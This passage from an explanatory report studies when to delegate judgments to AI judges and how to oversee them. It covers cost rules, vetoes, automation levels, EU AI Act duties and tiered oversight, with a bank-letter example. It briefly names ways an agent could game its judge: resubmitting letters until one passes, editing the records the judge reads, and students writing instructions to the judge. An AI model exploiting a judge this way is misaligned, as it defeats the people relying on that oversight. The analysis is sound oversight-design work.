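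Another method split each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones the model was unsure about. This helped with some factual questions but not with deception. When the question was whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening, so nobody was asked about the AI's behavior.

The results come from members of the public and one small model, so experts might have added more. There were also signs that people and the model had complementary strengths, since in one set of deception questions people were better at noticing social manipulation and the model was better at noticing technical threats. The Los Angeles court study was more encouraging, since staff with an AI tool were more accurate than staff without it. But those staff knew the legal requirements, and the study didn't compare them with the tool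 working alone.

In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents completed 8.4 percentage points more tasks on average when they worked with a "human" partner played by GPT-4.1. Giving the partner more initiative led to success on 27 tasks that had failed and failure on 13 that had succeeded. Because the partner was simulated, these results aren't evidence about how real people behave. Wu and colleagues also designed many of the tasks so that the partner had information the agent needed. The results still illustrate how a person can help without being a better judge, by knowing something the AI doesn't. For example, an officer who happens to know that an adviser's sister manages the fund can catch a conflict of interest that doesn't appear in any record available to the AI.

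### When a person adds nothing

A reviewer who always accepts the judge's verdicts can't improve individual ones. She can make them worse if she is less accurate than the judge on the cases she receives and has no information that it lacks. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, handing all 122 low-confidence questions to one unassisted person each would have produced about 11 more wrong answers than leaving them with the model. The model was likely to be wrong when its confidence was low, but that didn't mean a person was likely to be right. Jung and colleagues similarly found that people agreed with one another less often on the cases their system declined to decide (81.5%) than on the others (90.2%).

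Before escalating a type of case, the bank should therefore compare its officers with the judge on cases of that type whose correct answers it has established independently. If the judge does better, the officers' time is probably worth more elsewhere, such as on writing planted letters or checking the payment records. (The law may require a person to review the case anyway.)

Spot checks have a different purpose, which is to find some of the judge's errors, and a reviewer who is less accurate than the judge can still do that. The checks are useful only if some result would change what the bank does, so before the officers read the first letter, the bank should decide how many wrong passes would make it retrain the judge, narrow its job or stop using it. If even ten wrong passes in a sample of 200 would change nothing, the checks are not worth the 20 hours a month they take.

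## Combining the criteria: vetoes, weighted scores and expected cost

A judge may do well on some criteria and badly on others, so the bank needs a rule for combining them. Three are common:

- Under a veto rule, the bank sets a floor for each criterion and delegates only if the judgment clears every floor.
- Under weighted scoring, the bank scores the judgment on each criterion, multiplies each score by a weight, and delegates if the sum reaches a threshold.
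- Under an expected-cost rule, the bank adds the price of a verdict to the harm it expects from wrong ones, and delegates if the total is lower for the AI than for a person.

In symbols, the conditions for delegating are

$$\text{veto: } s_i \ge f_i \text{ for every } i \qquad \text{weighted: } \sum_i w_i s_i \ge T \qquad \text{cost: } c_A + e_A L < c_H + e_H L$$

where *s*, *f* and *w* are the scores, floors and weights, and *T* is the threshold. In the cost rule, *c* is the price of one verdict, *e* is the share of verdicts that are wrong passes, and *L* is the harm from one wrong pass. The subscripts stand for the AI and the human.

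### Where vetoes and weighted scores disagree

The table shows scores for two judgments on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 most favors delegation. The criteria have equal weights, the threshold for the average score is 6, and the floor for each criterion is 3.

| | Verifiability | Low stakes, reversible | Little pressure | Spot checks | Average | Weighted scoring | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
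| Judgment A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6.75 | Delegate | Don't delegate |
| Judgment B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Don't delegate | Delegate |

Weighted scoring reflects how strong a judgment is on each criterion, whereas a veto rule treats a 3 and a 10 alike. But a high average can hide a fatal weakness. If A scores 0 because the bank trains its agent on the judge's verdicts, the error rates that officers measured beforehand no longer apply, however high the other scores are.

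The bank could raise the threshold above 7.5, the highest average four equally weighted scores can reach when one is zero. That would exclude every judgment with a zero, but it would also exclude a judgment that scores 7 on everything. Giving half the total weight to adversarial pressure would lower A's average to 4.5, but a judgment with a zero on another criterion and 9s elsewhere would then average 7.5 and pass. Multiplying the scores would exclude any judgment with a zero, but a judgment with three 9s and a 1 would get 729 and still rank above one with four 5s, which would get 625.

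Adding scores also assumes that the gaps between them are meaningful. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that ratings such as "low" and "high" only put things in order, so arithmetic on them is undefined. The numberings he lists for a five-step scale include 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Under the first, a judgment rated medium on one criterion and high on another totals 7, while a judgment rated very high and very low totals 6. Under the second, the totals are 12 and 17, so the ranking reverses.

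Krisper also warns against correlated factors, which add little information. If an officer can check one letter easily, she can probably check a sample easily too, so scoring both verifiability and spot checks partly counts the same advantage twice.

### What engineers did about combined scores

Engineers have used combined scores for decades in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a product or process can fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection, where 10 means hardest to detect. These ratings correspond roughly to the stakes of a judgment, the AI judge's error rate and the detection lag. Teams traditionally multiplied the three ratings into a "risk priority number" and dealt with the highest-scoring failures first. A potentially fatal failure rated 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 therefore ranked below a moderate one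 rated 4 × 5 × 5 = 100.

Some practitioners add a veto to the product. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest (2020), the earlier approach required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its product. AIAG (2008), a US car-industry group, suggested that teams not use the product as their main measure of risk. AIAG (2019) then replaced it with a table of "action priorities" in a handbook written with its German counterpart, the VDA. SAE International (2021) introduced the same method in its own standard.

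The table assigns high, medium or low priority to all 1,000 combinations, with most emphasis on severity, then occurrence, then detection. These examples follow the version printed by Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic (2021), in *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management*:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |
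| 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | Low |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | High |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Low |

The new method gives both 10/2/2 and 4/5/5 low priority, so it doesn't reverse their order. It makes a difference when the fatal failure is somewhat more common. At 10/4/2 the product is still below 100, but the priority is high. The last row gets low priority because an occurrence of 1 means the failure can't physically happen, so nobody needs to detect it.

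*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares Action Priority with the product of the ratings on 10,000 simulated sets of ratings, using a product of 100 as the cutoff for action. Barsalou found 249 sets with high priority but a product below 100, and 625 with low priority but a product of at least 100. Real ratings aren't random, so the two methods could disagree more or less often in practice.

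The action priority table also has abrupt jumps. With severity 10 and detection 2, raising occurrence from 3 to 4 moves the priority straight from low to high. But a high priority is weaker than a veto, since the team can either improve its controls or document why the existing ones are adequate. A bank could likewise let a named person override one of its floors in writing.

According to Quality Digest, the handbook also doesn't let a team give human inspection a detection rating better than 6. Engineers would therefore not assume that moving a judgment from an AI to a person makes it safe.

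#### Risk matrices

A table can't fix the problem entirely, because it still sorts ratings into a few categories. Many organizations use tables called risk matrices to turn ratings of frequency and severity into priorities. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, under 10%), and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper recounts an example of Cox's in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the larger spill gets the higher rating, even though the smaller spills total 52.5 pounds a week.

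Risk matrices perform worst when frequent errors are mild and rare ones are severe. Cox found that in such cases they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Suppose the bank calls an error frequent if it happens more than 50 times a year and severe if it costs more than $50. It rates an error "medium" if it is frequent or severe but not both, and "low" if it is neither.

| Type of error | Errors a year | Cost of each | Rating | Yearly cost |
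|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 60 | $10 | Medium | $600 |
| Omitted commission | 40 | $40 | Low | $1,600 |
| Omitted family tie | 10 | $60 | Medium | $600 |

The most harmful type of error gets the lowest rating. This could plausibly happen with AI judges, since people tend to delegate many minor decisions and few important ones.

### Comparing the judge with a person

Krisper recommends estimating actual quantities instead of ratings, and the expected-cost rule does this. If an officer's time costs $50 an hour, her six-minute check of a letter costs $5. The AI's verdict costs $0.01. In the improved version of DISCLOSURE, the judge wrongly passes 30 of 10,000 letters (0.3%), and officers who miss 10% of deficient letters wrongly pass 20 (0.2%). Delegation is cheaper if

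$$0.01 + 0.003L < 5 + 0.002L \quad\Rightarrow\quad L < 4{,}990$$

so the bank should delegate until one wrong pass costs more than about $4,990. At $40 each, the monthly cost is $1,300 with the judge and $50,800 with the officers. At $10,000 each, it is $300,100 with the judge and $250,000 with the officers. (A fuller calculation would add the cost of wrong rejections.)

This rule is useful mainly because it compares the judge with whoever would otherwise do the work. Delegation may still make sense even though the judge makes 50% more wrong passes than the officers, because avoiding those ten extra errors costs $49,900 a month. If the judge made fewer wrong passes than the officers, delegation would be cheaper at any level of harm.

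The result depends on whose losses the bank counts. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, estimates the cost of an undetected error from the business a company loses when customers leave. That is reasonable for the company's own losses, but a customer who never learns of a hidden commission won't leave the bank, so the harm would be close to zero on this measure. The bank should count her $40 loss as well as its own.

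#### Applying the rule to individual letters

A bank can also use expected cost to decide which letters to escalate. DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold for an AI agent that can either act on its own prediction or ask a person. If *p* is the chance that the AI is right, acting costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average and asking costs *c*, so the AI should ask when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

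If a check costs $5 and an error costs $40, the bank should escalate any letter that the judge has less than an 87.5% chance of getting right. The formula assumes that the person checking the letters is never wrong. If she is wrong on a share *h* of the escalated letters, the threshold falls to 1 − *c*/*L* − *h*, or 77.5% when *h* is 10%.

The bank could instead escalate to a stronger model, which costs less than a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this arrangement with JEV as the first judge and GPT-6 as the stronger model. On the benchmark JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right in 60 of the 75 cases that JEV got wrong. Both models got the other 15 wrong, so no threshold for escalating from JEV to GPT-6 could correct those errors.

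### Estimates that may be wrong

An expected-cost calculation needs a good estimate of the model's accuracy, and the model's own confidence may not be one. DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated, and found it too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 percentage points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of online comments. Some of these gaps may reflect how readily a model escalates rather than mistaken confidence, since the study measured confidence only indirectly.

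If the judge is overconfident, the bank will let it decide letters that should be escalated to an officer. At the 87.5% threshold, a judge that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points will decide letters on which it is right only 77.5% of the time. Its errors on those letters cost an average of $9 per letter, while sending a letter to an infallible officer costs $5.

Telling the model about the costs may not help much. When DiSorbo and Ju told the small model Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, the share of its choices that minimized cost rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. That share reached 78.8% when the model could also reason at length. The bank would do better to measure the model's accuracy at each confidence level and have a program apply the threshold.

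#### How many checks the rule requires

Even without relying on the judge's confidence, the bank has to estimate its error rate from a sample. By the rule of three, *n* checks without an error rule out an error rate above about 3/*n*. To be confident that delegation is cheaper, even if officers never made mistakes, the bank needs

$$\frac{3}{n}L < 5 - 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > \frac{3L}{4.99}$$

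| Harm from one wrong pass | Clean checks needed | Officers' time |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | About 24 | 2.4 hours |
| $1,000 | About 600 | 60 hours |
| $10,000 | About 6,000 | 600 hours |
| $1 million | About 600,000 | 60,000 hours |

The saving stays at $4.99 a letter, but the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the harm. This supports the main objection to the expected-cost rule, that error rates are least known where they matter most. An officer could settle the $40 case in an afternoon, while the $1 million case would take 30 people about a year. If a bank put its best guess of 0.3% into the formula, it would get an equally precise answer in both cases, but only the $40 answer would deserve much trust.

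A bank can address this by using the upper bound instead of its best guess, as the table does. It will then delegate a high-stakes judgment only after collecting enough evidence. If it can't collect enough, it can at least calculate how much more it needs.

### When a single failure should rule out delegation

The best candidates for a veto are failures that make any estimate of expected cost unreliable. For instance, if the agent can edit the records that the judge reads, the bank doesn't know the judge's error rate, and a low price per verdict doesn't make up for that.

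A veto also makes sense when one mistake could be ruinous. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 billion has an expected cost of $5,000, but a bank can't average that loss over a million letters if the loss would bankrupt it. A floor is also harder to weaken unnoticed than a weight, because a manager eager to delegate can raise the weight on a favorable criterion by a few points without attracting attention, while lowering a published floor is an obvious concession.

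Each veto gives the bank another reason to refuse to delegate a judgment, so a long list of vetoes can rule out almost all delegation even if each requirement is sensible. If a judgment has an independent 80% chance of meeting each requirement, it will meet all of them 41% of the time when there are four and 11% of the time when there are ten.

A veto can also turn a small difference between judges into a large difference in cost. Suppose the bank refuses any judge that wrongly passes more than 0.25% of letters. It would accept a judge at 0.24% and refuse one at 0.26%, even though, at $40 per wrong pass, refusing the second judge costs the bank nearly $5 a letter. The expected-cost rule also has a threshold, but the two options cost about the same near it. If a wrong pass cost $5,000, just above the break-even point, choosing the judge by mistake would cost the bank one cent a letter.

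More seriously, a veto can keep a human judge who is worse than the AI. If the officers actually miss 30% of deficient letters, they wrongly pass 60 a month. The AI judge wrongly passes 30, but the 0.25% limit would still exclude it. The bank would then spend about $50,000 a month and let through twice as many deficient letters.

The remedy is to apply the same floor to the officers. They wrongly pass 0.6% of letters, so they fail too, and neither option is acceptable as it stands. The bank might then have both the officers and the AI check each letter, make purchases easier to cancel, or stop recommending the most complicated funds. In the meantime, it should use whichever judge does less harm for the money.

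### How the criteria affect one another

All three rules can go wrong if the bank assesses each criterion separately. In the improved version of DISCLOSURE, the judge misses 15% of deficient letters when the agent writes each letter once. If the agent can submit up to three versions and the verdicts are independent, the chance that a deficient letter eventually passes is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. Wrong passes rise from 30 to 77 a month, and the break-even harm falls from $4,990 to about $870. On a scorecard, the bank might take a few points off for adversarial pressure and leave the accuracy score unchanged.

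The pressure could also raise the officers' error rate, since a letter that misleads the judge may mislead a person too. The bank should therefore compare the officers and the judge on the same letters, including rewritten ones.

Spot checks lower the stakes by catching errors sooner. A monthly sample of 200 passed letters costs $1,000 and finds 0.6 wrong passes on average, so at $40 each the corrections are worth about $24. The sample is much more valuable for detecting a sharp rise in errors. If a change to the agent raised wrong passes from 30 to 300 a month, the officers would notice after about half a month on average, and the extra errors would have cost $5,400. With a yearly review, they would notice after six months on average, at a cost of $64,800. Monthly samples cost $12,000 a year, so they pay for themselves if the chance of such a change is at least one in five each year.

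The benefit of spot checks depends in turn on verifiability, and all of these effects can differ between kinds of letter. *Minimal Oversight* calculates together where to place evaluation, how much oversight to provide and when to divide up the work. This takes more work than filling in a scorecard, but it fits the problem better.

### Why checking can stop abruptly

The bank can choose a rule for combining criteria, but its officers still decide how carefully to read. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, accept an AI's output unchecked, or check it and redo the task if she finds an error. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. The model isn't specifically about AI judges, but an officer who can either read a letter or accept the judge's verdict has a similar choice.

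If the worker delegates a share *d* of her tasks and spends effort *s* on checking each one, the chance that a task succeeds is

$$p = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

Here *p_w* and *p_a* are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and φ(*s*) is the chance that her effort reveals an AI error. The terms cover tasks she does by hand, tasks the AI gets right, and AI errors that she finds and corrects. Both success and effort change linearly with *d*, so if delegating one task benefits her, delegating all of them benefits her most. Her best choice is therefore nearly always to delegate every task or none.

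In one of their examples, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success instead of failure is worth 14 units to her and 26 to her employer, which bears only 30% of the cost of her effort. If she is too poor at spotting AI errors to bother checking, working by hand gains her an expected 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units per task, before subtracting her effort. She therefore does every task by hand if each takes 1.3 units of effort, but delegates them all unchecked if each takes 1.5. The switch makes little difference to her, but for each task her employer saves 0.45 units of effort and loses 2.6 units of expected success.

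The earlier point that a wrong choice near the expected-cost threshold does little harm holds only for the person whose costs are in the formula. If the bank pays officers by the letter, a slightly higher monthly target could make it best for them to accept every verdict, even though customers and the bank would bear most of the harm.

A better AI can leave the employer worse off. If its success rate rises to 70%, working by hand is worth only 0.7 extra units to the worker, so a worker whose effort costs 1 unit per task switches to delegating unchecked, and her employer loses a net 1 unit per task. Access to AI tends to help the employer when the worker is good at checking.

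How abrupt the change is depends partly on the assumptions. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work. A department would also change more gradually than any single officer in it if its officers had different effort costs.

The model has little empirical support so far. Huang and colleagues show how to fit it to data using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients, which they present as an illustration, not a validation. The clinician matched the experts on 17 cases when working alone and on 15 with AI, while the AI alone matched them on 14. These differences are too small to tell whether the AI made the clinician less accurate. AI assistance cut the time per case by about a third.

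Huang and colleagues also find that rewarding visible checking makes workers check in more situations. But an officer can keep a letter open for six minutes without reading it. The bank can instead plant deficient letters and reward officers for catching them.

### A hybrid rule

The bank can use vetoes for failures that would make a cost estimate unreliable or a loss unbearable, and expected cost for everything else:

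1. Divide the job into groups of cases that differ in error rate or harm, and give a program whatever it can check.
2. For each group, rule out the judge if nobody can establish its error rate under the pressure it will face, or if one wrong pass could do more harm than the organization can absorb.
3. Apply the same tests to the person who would otherwise decide. If neither the judge nor the person passes, change the work.
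4. For the remaining groups, delegate if the judge is cheaper than the person even at the upper bound of its error rate.
5. Repeat the exercise when the model, the instructions, the number of cases or the use of the verdicts changes.

This decision doesn't use weighted scores, but a bank with hundreds of judgments to consider could use them to choose which to examine first. RELEASE fails at step 2 because three decisions a year are too few to establish an error rate.

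No veto applies in ANSWER KEY if the school restricts submissions. The reference answers let a teacher measure the error rate, and the school can correct a wrong mark. Students could exploit the judge by resubmitting answers or writing instructions to it, so the school should accept only one submission per question, limited to a short mathematical expression.

If a teacher's time costs $36 an hour and each answer takes her five seconds, marking 20,000 answers a night costs $1,000. Suppose an AI judge costs $20 a night, and she has checked 3,000 of its verdicts without finding an error. It then makes at most about 20 mistakes a night. If each takes $2 of staff time to sort out, the total is at most about $60 a night, and delegation is clearly right. Even with 20 mistakes a night, delegation would be cheaper as long as each mistake cost less than $49. A wrong mark that decides which class a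 student joins could easily cost more than that, so a teacher should re-mark the work of students near the cutoff.

In DISCLOSURE, programs check the deadline and compare each letter with the payment records. Before the bank delegates the rest, it has to limit the agent to one version of each letter and stop it from editing the records. Suppose again that the judge makes 24 of its 30 wrong passes on the 1,000 letters a month about funds with unusual fees. The officers' error rate is 0.2% both on these letters and on the others.

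| Who decides | Cost of checking | Wrong passes | Total if each costs $40 | Total if each costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, all letters | $100 | 30 | $1,300 | $30,100 |
| Officers, all letters | $50,000 | 20 | $50,800 | $70,000 |
| Officers for unusual fees, judge for the rest | $5,090 | 8 | $5,410 | $13,090 |

If a wrong pass does $40 of harm, the judge should decide every letter. At $1,000, the officers should decide the letters about unusual fees, because the break-even harm for those is about $227. This would take the officers 100 hours a month, compared with 1,000 hours for all the letters, and fewer deficient letters would go out than if either the judge or the officers decided everything. To justify leaving the other 9,000 letters to the judge at $1,000 per wrong pass, the bank would need about 600 clean checks from that group.

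The judge fails step 2 on family ties that appear in no record, because the bank can't measure how often the judge misses them. The officers fail step 3 for the same reason. The bank could require its advisers to declare which of their relatives manage funds, but paying people to read every letter would not solve the problem.

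## How much to delegate: levels of automation and human-in-the-loop schemes

The hybrid rule assigns each group of letters to either the judge or the officers. The bank could also let the judge suggest a verdict, or let it decide unless an officer objects. Psychologists and engineers worked out many of these intermediate arrangements decades ago for aircraft, control rooms and remote-controlled vehicles.

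In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues wrote a report on air-traffic control that listed what people did better than the machines of the time and what machines did better. People were better at detecting faint signals, recognizing patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from examples to general principles, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and with force, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, computing, and doing several things at once. The simplest way to use the list is to assign each function to whichever does it better.

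For DISCLOSURE, the list would assign the date arithmetic to a program and the judgment of materiality to an officer. But Fitts and his colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and people now ask language models to do much of what the list assigned to humans. A bank therefore has to measure how well its own judge performs instead of relying on the list.

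The report's advice on monitoring may be more useful today. It concluded that people watch machines poorly during long quiet periods, so machines should generally monitor people. In DISCLOSURE, an officer would decide on a letter first, and the judge would then look for anything she had missed. This adds almost no work for letters that officers already decide, such as those about funds with unusual fees.

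### Ten levels

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. The table paraphrases the condensed version that later writers usually give and applies it to the bank's judge.

| Level | What the computer does | In DISCLOSURE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An officer reads the letter and decides |
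| 2 | Offers every option | The judge lists every defect the letter might have |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It points to the two likeliest defects |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests "reject", and the officer decides |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The letter goes out when the officer clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes it in time | The letter goes out after 24 hours unless an officer stops it |
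| 7 | Acts, then always tells a person | The letter goes out, and an officer gets a report |
| 8 | Acts, and tells a person who asks | The letter goes out, and officers can open a log |
| 9 | Acts, and tells a person if it chooses to | The judge reports only the letters it finds notable |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | Letters go out, and officers hear nothing |

Delegation, as used here, starts at level 6, the first level at which a verdict can take effect without a person deciding the case. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the result of inaction from holding a letter to sending it. If the officers are away for a week, letters at level 5 pile up and miss the three-day deadline, while letters at level 6 go out unread.

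Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what people find out afterwards, which affects how long errors stay hidden. Level 9 is especially risky because a judge that overlooks family ties will see nothing notable in the letters that omit them, so it won't report those letters.

### Four functions, each at its own level

A single number can't describe a system that is highly automated in one respect and manual in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divide the work into four functions and let designers choose a level for each. In DISCLOSURE, they are:

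1. **Acquiring information:** collecting the letter, the payment records and the advisers' declarations.
2. **Analyzing it:** comparing the letter with the records and listing possible omissions.
3. **Choosing a decision:** passing or rejecting the letter.
4. **Carrying it out:** sending the letter or holding it back.

Suppose software already does the first two functions, and the mail system sends or holds a letter once it has a verdict, so the bank changes only the third. The judge still wrongly passes 30 letters a month, and, as in an earlier example, officers who can see its verdict catch only half of the wrong passes they read. One officer has 160 hours a month, enough to read 1,600 letters properly.

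| Level of the third function | Letters read before sending | Officers' time | Deficient letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: officers approve each letter | 10,000 | 1,000 hours | 15 |
| 6: one officer can veto | 1,600 | 160 hours | About 28 |
| 7: the judge decides and reports | 0 | 0 hours | 30 |

At level 6, a bank officer may stop any letter, but 84% of the letters go out without anyone reading them. For those letters, level 6 is no safer than level 7.

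Choosing which letters to read matters more than choosing between levels 6 and 7. If the officer spends 100 hours on the 1,000 letters about unusual fees, which contain 24 of the 30 wrong passes, she catches 12 of them and 18 deficient letters go out. If she also decides those letters without seeing the judge's verdict, at level 1, only 8 deficient letters go out, as under the hybrid rule. This takes no extra time, because she is already reading them.

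#### People first, then reliability

Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers first judge a choice of automation levels by its effects on human performance, mainly mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers then consider factors such as how reliable the automation is and how much harm its decisions and actions could cause. They can revise the levels and repeat the process.

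At level 6, the lone officer has six times as many letters in her queue as she can read, and she knows little about a letter until she opens it. She may also come to trust the judge too much or get out of practice, for the reasons given in the discussion of spot checks. The arrangement would therefore do badly on the first test even if the judge were very accurate.

Considering the effects on people first makes sense in a cockpit, where a pilot may have to take over within seconds. It makes less sense in ANSWER KEY, where no teacher needs to stay aware of 20,000 answers a night because she won't have to take over in the middle of the marking. The judge's reliability and the consequences of a wrong mark should come first, though someone still has to be able to mark the answers the teacher samples.

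### In, on and out of the loop

People often reduce the levels to three labels. Definitions vary, but they usually amount to the following:

- **Human in the loop:** no verdict takes effect until a person approves it (levels 1 to 5).
- **Human on the loop:** verdicts take effect unless a person who is watching steps in (level 6, and level 7 if she can still reverse the action).
- **Human out of the loop:** verdicts take effect without anyone watching the individual cases (levels 8 to 10).

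The labels describe a person's place in the process, but not whether she has the time, information, authority and competence to change the result.

A person in the loop can still have too little time to review each case. As calculated earlier, one officer who has to approve all 10,000 letters has less than a minute for each.

She also needs the right information. If she sees only the letter, she can't find a commission that appears only in the payment records. Fitts and his colleagues similarly argued that controllers who take over in an emergency need to know what the traffic was doing at that moment and shortly before.

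Even if the officer finds the problem, she may lack the authority to stop the letter in time. If stopping it requires a manager's signature and the manager takes two days to reply, a 24-hour veto window will close first. An officer who has never learned what counts as a material conflict can also approve a deficient letter, even with all the time, records and authority she needs.

For these reasons, an arrangement with a human in the loop can protect customers less than one without. Suppose the officer with a minute per letter catches one in ten of the judge's wrong passes, so 27 deficient letters go out. A second bank lets its judge send every letter at once. Each week, its officers read the letters about unusual fees without seeing the verdicts, and customers can cancel for 30 days. If the officers catch 90% of the wrong passes they read, they find about 22 of the 30 in time, using 100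 hours a month instead of 160. About 8 stay uncorrected. (This assumes that customers who receive a corrected letter act on it.)

### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

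- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so an arrangement at level 6 or 7 could comply. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule in areas such as policing and border control.

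These requirements cover information and authority fairly directly. Article 26 adds that organizations using such a system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so the officer with a minute per letter would have to argue that her workload makes effective oversight impossible.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act's list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, so ANSWER KEY could be high-risk if the school were in the EU, even though it is the easiest of the three cases to delegate. The developer might argue for an exemption because matching answers to a key is a narrow procedural task. Checking letters for conflicts of interest isn't obviously on the list, and neither is RELEASE.

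The duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July moved them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2026) addresses agents more directly. It advises organizations to assess the risks before deployment, limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define checkpoints that require a person's approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

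If a bank put a checkpoint before each letter because letters can't be unsent, it would bring back the 10,000 monthly approvals. A checkpoint before the agent recommends a new type of fund would come up far less often, so an officer could spend a day on each. She would miss faults in individual letters but could catch a conflict that would otherwise recur in hundreds of them.

### Tiers that can go down as well as up

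Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a scheme for teams that share work with AI. It has four tiers:

| Tier | What the AI does | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Assisted | Supports a person who does the work | Everything, as part of doing it |
| 2: Supervised | Produces the output | Every output, before delivery |
| 3: Monitored | Produces the output | A sample, after delivery |
| 4: Bounded | Works alone within set limits | Exceptions and periodic audits |

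A team can also ban AI from a task altogether. At every tier, a named person remains accountable for the output.

To choose a tier, the team rates how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has done on that type of task. The team then looks up the tier in a table. For example, a well-defined, easily verified, low-harm task goes to tier 4 if the AI has a long record of success. A task that is poorly defined or hard to verify never rises above tier 1, however good the AI's record. The table has no entry for 7 of the 36 possible combinations of task definition, ease of verification and AI track record.

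ANSWER KEY could reach tier 4. In DISCLOSURE, the judgment of adequacy probably rates medium on definition and verifiability, and the judge has an established record. The table gives tier 2 if the harm is low or medium and tier 1 if it is high. Under either tier, officers read all the letters, which costs $50,000 a month, whereas the expected-cost rule favored using the judge when a wrong pass cost $40. Three or four categories are too coarse to capture that difference. The bank could reach tier 3 if it defined "material" more precisely and rated the harm as low.

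RELEASE falls under the ban, which Bara defines as prohibiting any AI involvement. This seems too strict, because a model could point out a missing test and the reviewers could confirm the gap themselves.

#### Promotion and demotion

An AI must complete at least three work cycles to reach tier 2, five more to reach tier 3 and eight more to reach tier 4. To move up, it also needs an error rate below the tier's threshold and no critical errors, and the team must have the resources for the checks at the new tier. With two-week cycles, moving from tier 1 to tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks.

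Demoting a task is much faster than promoting it, since any team member can do it immediately without formal approval. A critical error, two consecutive cycles above the error threshold, or a shortage of people to do the checks also triggers demotion. Bara chose this asymmetry because teams under pressure tend to delegate too much too soon.

The idea is sound, but the number of cycles is a poor measure of evidence. In Bara's invented example, a software team checks two AI-written tests in one cycle and finds both correct. Eight such cycles would give 16 clean checks, which rule out only error rates above about 17%. If the bank checked 20% of its letters, the rate Bara suggests for teams without past data, it would have about 2,000 checks after one month. A better rule would require a minimum number of checks and enough cycles to show how the judge handles changes.

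Demotion can also be expensive. If an officer demotes the bank's judge from tier 3 because of a false alarm, the monthly cost of review rises from $10,000 for 20% sampling to $50,000 for reading every letter. With monthly cycles, the judge needs five months to return to tier 3, so the mistake costs an extra $200,000. At $40 per wrong pass, preventing all 30 each month would save only $6,000 over those five months. Weekly cycles would cut the cost of the false alarm to about $46,000 and still provide more than 400 checks per cycle.

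If the bank doesn't have enough reviewers to spend 200 hours a month sampling letters at tier 3, it won't have enough to spend 1,000 hours reading them all at tier 2. Bara says elsewhere that a team without enough people for the checks should change its plans instead of skipping the checks. For the bank, that would mean sending fewer letters until it had enough officers, so it should decide in advance which recommendations it would stop making.

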